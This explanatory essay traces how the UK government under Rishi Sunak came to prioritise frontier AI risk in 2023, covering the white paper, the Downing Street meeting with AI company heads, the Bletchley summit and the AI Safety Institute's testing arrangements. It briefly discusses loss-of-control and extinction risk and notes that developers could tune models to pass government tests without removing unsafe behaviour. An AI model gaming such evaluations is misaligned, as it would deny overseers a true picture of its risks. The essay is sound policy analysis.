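# Why the UK government made frontier AI risk a priority in 2023

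## British AI policy before the change

During 2023 the British government under Rishi Sunak made the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a priority of the Prime Minister's office. In March its AI policy mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly. By November it had hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and announced a state institute to test AI models. Participants and observers disagree about why. Some credit Sunak's own convictions, some Britain's search for a role after it left the European Union, and some the influence of a small community of people who had worried about AI catastrophe for years. Judging between these explanations requires knowing the earlier policy, which was more developed than the speed of the change suggests.

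### Institutions and terms

"No 10" means the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street, including its officials and political advisers. A special adviser is a political appointee who works for a minister. Unlike permanent civil servants, special advisers need not be impartial between the parties, and they normally lose their jobs when their minister does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), rather than No 10, was formally responsible for AI. Sunak created it in February 2023 and put it under Michelle Donelan. A white paper is a formal statement of policy that ministers present to Parliament, often ahead of legislation. Below, "the white paper" means the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Donelan presented on 29 March.

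A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. A familiar example is the large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes as better models appear. The government settled on that term in September 2023. Frontier AI is distinct from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The UK government noted in a paper on scenarios for 2030 that a frontier model could be risky without being an AGI.

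Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from a biological or cyber attack that AI made possible. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A minister can believe that AI might help someone make a pathogen and still think talk of extinction is absurd, so it matters which risk a document means.

### From the House of Lords to the National AI Strategy

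The proposal for a global AI summit in Britain came from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Lords appointed in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out in April 2018. The committee had discussed superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human abilities, but thought it a poor guide to policy. It concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature": a few companies' control of data, prejudice in automated decisions, systems whose workings nobody could explain, and disruption to jobs.

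Some witnesses wanted AI regulation immediately, but few could tell the committee what the rules should be. The committee decided that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing regulators should handle AI within their own sectors. This was still government policy in March 2023 under Sunak, after three other prime ministers had left office.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called ministers' statements about Britain "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful", given how much the United States and China were investing. Microsoft had told the committee that China and India each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in a year when Britain produced 7,000. Britain did have strong universities, law firms, institutions such as the BBC, and long experience in diplomacy. Researchers in Cambridge had also warned the committee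 of an AI arms race in which countries might disregard safety. The members doubted that the United States would prevent one, because its administration seemed uninterested and a few companies dominated the field. They also doubted that China would, because it showed little wish to limit the state's own use of AI. They therefore recommended a summit in London by the end of 2019, at which governments, industry, academia and civil society would meet "on as equal a footing as possible" to draw up a common framework for ethical AI.

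The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, questioned the dismissal of superintelligence, suggesting that the Lords might have missed "the existential risk in the room". It cited a survey in which AI researchers on average gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The same researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was already doing so in 2022. The committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, later changed his view considerably. In a January 2026 speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he told the Lords that no method exists to control smarter-than-human systems, and backed international red lines prohibiting their development until scientists broadly agree on how to do it safely.

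Seventeen months after the Lords' report, Prime Minister Boris Johnson made a similar offer. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), he invited the world to a London summit the next year, at which Britain would assemble "the broadest possible coalition" behind common principles for new technology. He also asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, that this remark turned attention back to the most extreme risks. They wrote the history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that took part in the debates it describes. Their interpretation seems to me to read too much into a line that was probably a joke, since the same passage mentions "terrifying limbless chickens".

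Most of the speech is about surveillance: household devices that record their owners, algorithms that decide on mortgages, and governments that censor private messages. Johnson said he was "profoundly optimistic" about technology and rejected "anti-scientific pessimism". No policy followed immediately, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge.

The UK government's first substantial statement on extreme risk came two years later, in its *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Nearly all of the strategy concerns skills, investment, the spread of AI through the economy, and light regulation. But in a section on long-term safety near the end, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which could change Britain and other countries in ways nobody could predict. Non-aligned AGI would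 pursue aims that conflict with human ones. In an earlier passage, the government conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but added that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, gave the Office for AI, a small government unit, the task of coordinating an assessment of long-term AI risks across departments. The government planned to set up horizon scanning on AI safety within six months, and to work over a year or more with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. The section on these risks committed no money, and the government said its "first focus" was on systems that already existed. Still, the government was already considering catastrophic AI risk fourteen months before ChatGPT was released and a year before Sunak became Prime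 Minister.

The next document took the opposite approach. On 18 July 2022 ministers published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) through the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which was then responsible for AI policy. In the accompanying statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2022), they promised a country where AI companies could "innovate, grow, and flourish". Regulators would govern particular uses of AI, preferably through guidance and voluntary measures. The law firm Burges Salmon highlighted the instruction that regulators should attend to "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Loss of control over AI was a highly hypothetical risk in 2022. Johnson resigned that summer, his successor Liz Truss lasted 49 days, and Sunak took office a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

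### The white paper of March 2023

In its 2021 strategy, the government had promised a white paper for early 2022. It published the white paper more than a year late and kept the approach of the July paper. Existing regulators would apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a right to contest decisions), with no new legal duties at first and no new AI regulator. In her foreword, Donelan presented this as a benefit of Brexit, saying that Britain was now "free to establish a regulatory approach" that would make it an AI superpower.

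The white paper mentions existential risk in a box about a proposed central unit for monitoring risks across the economy. The unit would watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks. The next paragraph says that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Elsewhere the white paper illustrates the harms of AI with deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, biased credit scoring, household devices that gather private data, disinformation, and phishing attacks. None of these is a catastrophe in the sense used here. If anything, the white paper treats extreme risk with less concern than the 2021 sentence did.

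Foundation models had their own section, and the case against regulating them rested on the principle that government should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot that summarises a long article. The same chatbot might also give medical advice, which is far riskier, so on this view the rules should apply to the medical advice. A foundation model can support both uses, and the UK government argued that making its developer responsible for everything others might do with it would "hamper innovation". Ministers also said that researchers had reached no consensus on how these models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that premature rules could stifle the industry. The government therefore considered specific action on foundation models "premature"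 because it might stifle innovation, keep people from adopting AI and distort a thriving sector.

This argument had a gap, which the government partly admitted. Language models serve so many purposes that they were unlikely to fall within "the remit of any single regulator", yet the whole plan depended on single regulators. Not knowing what a model can do is a good reason to avoid writing detailed rules for it, but it is also a good reason to have someone test it. The white paper went some way towards this. It made language models "a core focus" of monitoring and suggested that government might track the computing power that developers use in training, perhaps with "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". It then asked for the public's views on using computing power in this way.

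Lord Clement-Jones, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, criticised the plan for its "toothless exhortation" and for failing to regulate AI development where no regulator existed.

The white paper also mentions the Foundation Model Taskforce, which at this stage had little to do with catastrophic risk. The government had announced the taskforce earlier in March, in an update to its foreign and security strategy, and announced its funding in April. Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, described a team from government and industry that would choose investments in foundation models "to ensure the UK builds its capability". The April announcement mentioned "safe and reliable" models, but as part of a plan for sovereign capabilities and wide adoption.

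### March to November 2023

Events soon overtook the consultation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed much of the white paper in CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), but remarked that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March". The main steps were these:

- 29 March: DSIT publishes the white paper.
- April: The government announces £100 million for the Taskforce.
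- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the extinction statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- June: Sunak announces that Britain will host a global summit on AI safety.
- June: The government appoints the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the Taskforce and turns its work towards safety.
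- September: The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- October: Sunak tells an audience at the Royal Society that Britain will not "rush to regulate".
- November: Governments meet at Bletchley Park and endorse a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- November: The Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

By October 2023 the government had become alarmed about AI but still declined to legislate, so the legal position had changed little. Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He was repeating the argument of the white paper, and the Lords had made a similar one in 2018.

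### Four decisions and three explanations

"Making AI risk a priority" covers several choices, and they need not have had the same cause:

1. The government decided to treat catastrophic risk from AI, including existential risk, as a serious matter for the Prime Minister.
2. It decided to host an international summit.
3. It turned a Taskforce that was supposed to build British capability into one that worked on safety.
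4. It limited the summit to the risks of frontier AI, leaving most of the harms listed in the white paper to other forums.

Concern about AI risk, a summit and a Taskforce working on safety could easily have arisen separately. Johnson wanted a summit though he had no particular fear of AI, and the Lords wanted one about ethics. A worried government could have sent its experts to a meeting hosted by others, or kept the Taskforce focused on buying computers.

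If Sunak's personal conviction was the cause, the turning points should come soon after he met a person or an argument that persuaded him. No 10 should have acted before DSIT, and Sunak should have chosen people who shared his concern. He should also have made sacrifices for the policy, such as spending money in a tight year or quarrelling with his own party. His interest should have continued after it could no longer win him votes.

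If the government was positioning the UK after Brexit, the diplomatic calendar and the actions of Brussels and Washington should help explain its decision. The wish to host should have come before the fear of AI, as it did in 2018 and 2019, and those pushing for the change should include diplomats and ministers interested in investment. The results should suit a middle-sized country that cannot outspend the United States or China: a summit, an institute, a subject that no rival had yet claimed, and no law that might send companies elsewhere.

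The remaining explanation is the influence of the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and campaigners who focus on catastrophic risk. Some of them are connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. If this community prompted the change, its ideas should appear in its own papers before they appear in government documents, and people it had trained, funded or employed should have been involved in the Taskforce and the summit. Policy should also share its priorities, giving much more attention to dangerous capabilities and loss of control than to bias and jobs. The 2021 passage on non-aligned AGI and the white paper's interest in computing power both fit this explanation, though an attentive civil servant could have picked up both from general reading.

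The AI companies could have worked through any of these channels, by persuading Sunak, offering investment, or lending their authority to the safety community's warnings. All three explanations predict a summit, so the fact that Britain held one does little to distinguish between them. The summit's restriction to frontier risks seems more informative, since the safety community feared those risks most, but a government looking for a subject that no one else had claimed might have chosen the same limit. It is more useful to know who proposed each step, to whom and when, and whether Sunak had already made up his mind.

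## The warnings of spring 2023 and the meeting of 24 May

In March 2023 British ministers talked about AI mainly as an industry to develop, but by the end of May the Prime Minister was reassuring the public about the risk of human extinction. Most of this happened in public, so the dates show which warnings came early enough that they could have changed ministers' minds.

### From the race to the guardrails

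In his *Spring Budget 2023 speech* (Hunt, 2023) on 15 March, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, presented AI as a business that Britain should help to grow and did not mention any danger from it. He promised around £900 million for a supercomputer, a "sandbox" to help companies get new products to market faster, clearer intellectual property rules so that developers of generative AI could "access the material they need", and a prize of £1 million a year for the best British AI research.

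Hunt made his remark about winning an AI race a month later, at the launch of Politico's British technology service, which City A.M. covered in *Jeremy Hunt throws out concerns over job losses*. He did not "buy" the argument that AI could destroy jobs. He accepted that people might use the technology badly, but said, "I don't believe it's possible to opt out of this race" (Startups Magazine, 2023). He said Britain had to win it and be "super smart" about regulation. According to Finextra's *Jeremy Hunt dismisses AI warnings and insists UK leads the AI race*, he had asked ChatGPT whether he was a good chancellor, and it had answered that Sunak was chancellor.

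In the week of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand researchers and technologists signed it. Ritchie and colleagues list Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell among the signatories. Ian Hogarth, who later led the Taskforce, also signed, and argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race to "god-like AI".

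The signatories described the AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race", as quoted in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. According to International Business Times UK's *The UK will lead on limiting the dangers of artificial intelligence*, they asked whether people should "risk the loss of control of our civilization" and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide. They also wanted new regulators, certification of AI systems and rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

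Politico immediately connected the letter with British policy in its headline of 29 March, "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm" (cited in Institute for Government, 2023). On 17 April the Conservative MP Damian Collins referred to the letter in the House of Commons, arguing that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. But the letter had no visible effect on ministers in its first few weeks, and Hunt's line about opting out sounds like a rejection of it.

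At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. He said that he partly regretted his life's work. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running", but perhaps not after that, and that he was "not sure there is a solution". Hinton was harder to dismiss than Musk because he had helped to invent the technology and had given up his job to speak about its dangers.

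In mid-May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that AI could do "significant harm to the world" and asked for regulation. Verdict (2023) included his appearance in its timeline of that spring.

The government had put innovation first in March, but on 18 May Sunak publicly took a more cautious tone (Bloomberg Government, *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation*, 2023). The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, were due to begin their summit in Hiroshima the next day, and he had already discussed AI regulation with other leaders at a Council of Europe summit earlier that week. He told the journalists travelling with him that AI could help the economy and public services, but that companies had to develop it safely and "with guardrails in place". His spokesman added that no country could solve the problem alone and that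 "the starting point for us is safety".

The Press Association noted "a hardening in tone" from Sunak in a report published by LBC as *Rishi Sunak* (2023). The change was modest. Sunak said that guardrails had "been our regulatory approach" all along, and the threats mentioned in the report were disinformation and job losses (BT had just announced that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs). He said nothing that day about extinction or a loss of human control.

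The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) describes how the G7 leaders then agreed that generative AI needed governing and set up a forum for further talks. By the time Sunak met the heads of the AI companies, he had discussed AI with foreign leaders at two summits, and No 10 was presenting it as an international problem.

### The joint statement

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Chloe Smith, who was running DSIT during Donelan's maternity leave, joined them. No 10 and the companies issued a joint statement the same day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023). It is the best evidence of what happened, because the participants agreed to it before anyone knew what would follow.

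Much of it could have come from the white paper. Sunak called AI "the defining technology of our time" and defended the government's "agile" approach. He said that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter, "as agreed at the G7", and that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" about guardrails. The account of the risks was new. Sunak and the three executives had discussed dangers "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They had also discussed voluntary measures the companies were considering and ways countries might work together on safety and regulation.

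Eight weeks earlier, the government had mentioned existential risk in a text box about a proposed monitoring unit. Now the Prime Minister had discussed it with the people building the technology and had said so publicly. The careful wording does not show who raised the subject or whether Sunak found it convincing.

The statement also mentions the Taskforce, in a slightly muddled passage. The company heads agreed to work with it on using AI to improve public services, which was close to its original purpose. The next sentence adds a second job, to "advance approaches to AI safety" that would inform other countries. The Taskforce's turn towards safety had therefore begun, at least in writing, before Hogarth's appointment in June.

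The statement does not mention a summit or companies giving the government access to their models. Both became central to British policy within three weeks.

### The extinction statement and Sunak's reply

On 26 May, two days after the meeting, the Guardian reported that the government was rethinking its approach to regulation, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI*. CryptoSlate summarised the story as saying that events had overtaken the white paper and that stricter rules might follow. Meanwhile, according to Verdict, British officials were telling the Financial Times that they wanted something less "draconian" than European law and less "blasé" than the American attitude.

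On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. Unlike the pause letter, the statement didn't ask companies to stop anything or call for any other specific action, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who had urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. He also said that regulators could deal with present harms such as disinformation at the same time.

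Sunak shared the statement on Twitter that day, writing that "the government is looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters that people worried by reports of an existential risk should "be reassured". He said Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and other countries, and that he would raise AI with President Biden in Washington the following week.

Sunak's response to a warning about human extinction was unusually direct for a head of government, but he was much less direct when journalists asked what he himself believed. On 7 June, he appeared to accept the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering" (LBC, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*, 2023). When asked on 12 June, beside Hassabis, whether there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs, misuse by "bad actors" and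 technology that might behave in ways its makers had not expected (The Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*).

The policy on regulation had not changed either. After the extinction statement, Freddie Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* pointed out that ministers were still wary of new laws or a new regulator. Two weeks later, another article in the New Statesman noted that the government had been briefing journalists about a tougher approach, but questioned whether it had adopted one. The only concrete change the article identified was the coming summit. Sunak had started to treat the risk as serious but had not accepted that it called for a law.

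### Three later accounts of the meeting

The joint statement does not specify who raised the dangers on 24 May or where the idea of a summit came from. Later accounts do, but they conflict.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) drew on two people with knowledge of the meeting. In its account, the two sides politely discussed economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November, and got each to agree to let the government examine new models before release.

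Sunak gave nearly the opposite account in 2026 on a podcast presented by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in an episode titled *AI's Mythos Moment* (Tools and Weapons). He said the three men came to Downing Street to tell him that AI was improving at a speed that surprised even them, and that political leaders needed to prepare for its risks. He said he thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this", proposing a dedicated meeting of world leaders with the companies present. He gave the New York Times a similar but milder account, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in which the three had talked about government, jobs and national security.

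Ritchie and colleagues give the company heads an even larger part. In their history, the three discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. This account is secondhand, taken from a 2024 Politico article by Vincent Manancourt.

The timing in TIME's version is a problem because the extinction statement came out six days after the meeting. Sunak could not have read about it in the news by then. The three had presumably signed it some time before publication, so he might have heard of it privately, perhaps from one of them. TIME's sources may also have confused the meeting with a later conversation. They are unlikely to have been thinking of the pause letter, since none of the three had signed it. The surprise also seems a little exaggerated, because Sunak had been talking publicly about guardrails for days and Altman had just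 come from warning the Senate.

Sunak's own account has a different weakness. On 30 May 2023 he said that he had met the company heads to discuss "the guardrails that we need to put in place". This suggests that he set the agenda, and Verdict's timeline, written only days later, also says that the three were invited. In the podcast he remembered the three appearing together on one other occasion, at a congressional hearing, but Altman had testified that May without Hassabis or Amodei. By 2026 Sunak was also an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He may be sincere, but a story in which responsible companies raised the alarm suits them as well as him.

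On the first question, the evidence from 2023 slightly favours TIME. Sunak probably already intended to discuss risk before his visitors arrived. On the summit, the evidence favours Sunak. If he had just invited three of the most important people in AI to a global summit, a joint statement about Britain's international leadership would have been a natural place to announce it, although governments sometimes save up announcements. Ritchie and colleagues could also be right. One of the executives may have said that Britain should bring countries together, and Sunak may have gone to his staff the next morning with what he now remembers as his own idea. In the joint statement, though, Sunak is the one who argues that Britain could lead.

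Whoever suggested the summit, Sunak had Biden's agreement to it by the end of his visit to Washington on 7 and 8 June, about two weeks after the meeting. He was already looking for an international role on AI when the warnings and the company heads arrived, so neither had to overcome any reluctance. The meeting may well have convinced him that the matter was urgent.

### "Early or priority access"

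In a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers including "the most extreme risks of all". He announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had therefore agreed to give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

No other country had an agreement like it, but the phrase was vague. "Early" suggests that officials would see a model before the public did, but a company could arguably have kept its word by giving British researchers "priority" over other customers for a product already on sale. According to TIME, No 10 had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the government had obtained.

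The main dispute was over model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that together more or less are the model. Anyone who holds them can run the model on their own computers and study its internal workings. The government could have used the weights to test models on secure machines and ask them about classified subjects such as nuclear weapons, without the companies watching. Otherwise, its staff would be sending questions to a computer belonging to the company under test.

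The government asked the companies for their model weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions protecting them from theft. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them too, including undemocratic ones. British officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and admitted privately that it had been a mistake. They also concluded that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies, because they could not test the models without the companies' consent.

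That left the problem that a company able to see the tests might adjust a model to pass them without removing the unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to enter no classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that required the same skills. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

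The promise had some practical value. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes as a sign of how much the institute is trusted. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

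But access remained voluntary because AISI has no regulatory power. The Star reports that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment it had made at a 2024 summit when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without important safety information. That commitment, also voluntary, was about publishing risk assessments rather than sharing models.

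### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics saw this as a clear case of regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Max von Thun co-wrote a Guardian article, *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. In it he accused the government of putting the views of large technology companies before those of civil society, and said the summit dwelt on "far-fetched existential risks" at the expense of everyday harms. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues more broadly that talk of existential risk in 2023 drew attention away from passing new laws, and enforcing existing ones, that would have held companies to account.

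On this view, a company loses little by warning about extinction, and the warning makes its product sound powerful, directs attention to systems that do not exist yet, and makes the company an indispensable adviser on how to control them. Critics could point to Altman's behaviour. In mid-May he asked the Senate for regulation. On 25 May, the day after he met Sunak, he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned rules, though he withdrew the threat a day later. AI Now adds that within fifteen months of the Senate hearing he was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision.

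Sunak replied in October, shortly before the summit. He quoted the extinction statement in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). In the passage reproduced in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he said that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this risk now and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that political leaders had a duty to act when so many leading developers were themselves warning of it. He also said that the only organisations testing AI for safety were the ones building it, so he wanted the state to run its own tests. A government that only wanted to please the companies would have had little reason to hire experts to look for faults in their products.

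Hinton had left the industry, and the pause letter called for the companies to stop their most important work for half a year, which counts against the claim that the warnings were a commercial trick. The order of events also counts against it. Ministers had decided against new AI laws by March, before the company heads came to Downing Street, so nobody needed to frighten them into that decision.

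The companies probably did not create Britain's interest in AI risk, but they had a great deal of influence over what Britain could do about it. Once the government had chosen to rely on voluntary access, it depended on the companies' goodwill, and the dispute over weights shows that officials knew this. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid that kind of relationship "if you're in a purely voluntary regime".

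### Why 2023, and why Britain

The extinction statement cannot have started the change, because it came twelve days after the guardrails remark and six days after the meeting. At most it made the summit easier to announce, since Sunak could point to hundreds of experts who shared the concern. In early June the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, mentioned the statement and wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Many people had the same impression at the time.

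The pause letter and Hinton's resignation came early enough to have had an influence. Judging by Hunt's remarks in April, the letter alone seems to have had little effect. Hinton's resignation, Altman's testimony, the preparations for the G7 and any private advice from Sunak's advisers all came between those remarks and 18 May. It is not possible to tell from public statements how much influence each had.

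Another, more basic explanation for the timing is that AI had improved. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to prepare the summit for Sunak, gave this reason in evidence to Parliament. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected models released in 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times that investment, so a safety summit in 2023 would come just before them. If he was right, the warnings and the government's response had partly the same cause, since Hinton and Sunak had both seen what the new models could do.

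Other governments faced the same models and heard the same warnings. Altman testified in Washington before he came to London, and every leader at the G7 summit in Hiroshima agreed that generative AI needed governing. That May, members of the European Parliament responded by proposing legal duties for the providers of large language models. The pause letter had called for similar measures, including regulators, certification and liability. Sunak took up the letter's warnings but chose to hold a summit and set up a team to test models instead of adopting the measures it proposed.

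## What Rishi Sunak believed and what he stood to gain

Sunak was interested in technology long before he spoke about its dangers. He has an MBA from Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, and spent 14 years in finance before he entered politics, partly investing in technology companies. He described this career to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advises former ministers on whether they may take particular jobs, and the committee recorded it in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). On the Tools and Weapons podcast, he said he had thought about AI before he took office, having worked in California, and had wanted Britain to be "positioning itself well".

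### What he knew before May 2023

In January 2023 Sunak made five pledges to voters, on inflation, economic growth, the health service, debt and migrants crossing the Channel in small boats (Politics.co.uk, *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*, 2023). None was about AI, though he saw AI as a source of growth.

Sunak probably saw GPT-4 before the public did. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), about a job at Microsoft, lists his meetings with technology companies, taken from government records. At a meeting on 13 February 2023, OpenAI discussed using AI in public services with him and demonstrated "a multimodal large language model", which works with images or sound as well as text. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later.

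The white paper came out six weeks after the demonstration and discussed existential risk in only part of a text box, so if Sunak was alarmed in February, he did not change the policy. The official notes of his other meetings that spring are mostly about business. He talked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about its investment in Britain, and to the software company Oracle about its work in Britain and about teaching mathematics up to the age of 18, one of his favourite causes.

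One entry records Sunak meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April to discuss the "opportunities and risks" of frontier AI, a month earlier than any other source dates that conversation. It is probably a misdated record of the 24 May meeting. In the Anthropic letter, ACOBA says that he met the company only once in a discussion of this kind, in May.

So personal conviction can explain the government's shift only if Sunak changed his mind in the spring of 2023, or at least started caring much more about something he already partly knew. That is possible, since many people who had used chatbots for months became worried that spring, when Hinton and others warned of the risks.

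### The Royal Society speech

Sunak gave his fullest account of the risks at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. He began by saying that the easy speech, "the one in my heart I really want to give", would be about AI's opportunities.

Sunak was less definite about the larger dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it. He described a complete loss of control of AI as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He repeated the Center for AI Safety's comparison of extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then told people not to lose sleep over it.

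Sunak argued that leaders had a duty to respond to the developers' own warnings because the consequences would be terrible if the risk turned out to be real. He could make that argument without thinking extinction likely. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could accept it, and so could a politician who privately thought the idea far-fetched but didn't feel entitled to overrule Hinton.

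Sunak's line about companies "marking their own homework" reveals more about policy. To justify the new AI Safety Institute, he said that the companies did not always understand what their models could become capable of, that they were competing to build the best ones fastest, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. James Titcomb had reported Ian Hogarth using the homework phrase a month earlier, in the Telegraph article *'This is his climate change'* (2023). Sunak kept the phrase and was still making the same argument on the podcast in 2026.

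Sunak's argument that AI companies should not be left to check their own safety fits awkwardly with his refusal to "rush to regulate". Under a voluntary system, others could test the companies' models, but the companies could still decide whether to submit them. Sunak called the refusal "a point of principle" because Britain believed in innovation. When journalists asked him about it afterwards, City A.M. reported, he said that encouraging innovation had "historically" served the country well. Unlike his other reason, that nobody yet understood the technology well enough, the innovation argument would not weaken as the new AI Safety Institute learned more. Sunak did not make clear in the speech what the institute would have to find before he wanted a law.

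He also promised that leading on AI safety would bring Britain jobs and investment. It was right "morally", he said, and "also the right thing economically", because "the future of AI is safe AI". The last third of the speech covered supercomputers, self-driving cars, dementia and faster paperwork for benefits tribunals. The speech was also political. Three times he contrasted the right thing with the easy thing, and he asked the public to trust him with "long-term decisions", a phrase from the Conservatives' conference slogan that month.

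Sunak's speech argued for guarding against AI disasters rather than predicting them, but many listeners heard mainly the frightening part. Heale (2023) suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" in the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that he was dwelling on speculative catastrophes while AI was already doing harm. Both reactions are understandable, since prime ministers rarely mention extinction.

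### What he spent on it

The main thing Sunak gave up for AI safety was his own time. In the 2026 podcast, he said he had asked for a global summit on a subject no summit had covered before, and wanted it "in six months". His officials reacted like the civil servants in the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, who say "that's brave, Prime Minister" as a warning. He told them he would champion the idea himself and talk to other leaders. He raised it with President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, while his team visited capitals and companies. He also invited China, although leaving it out would have been "the path of least resistance".

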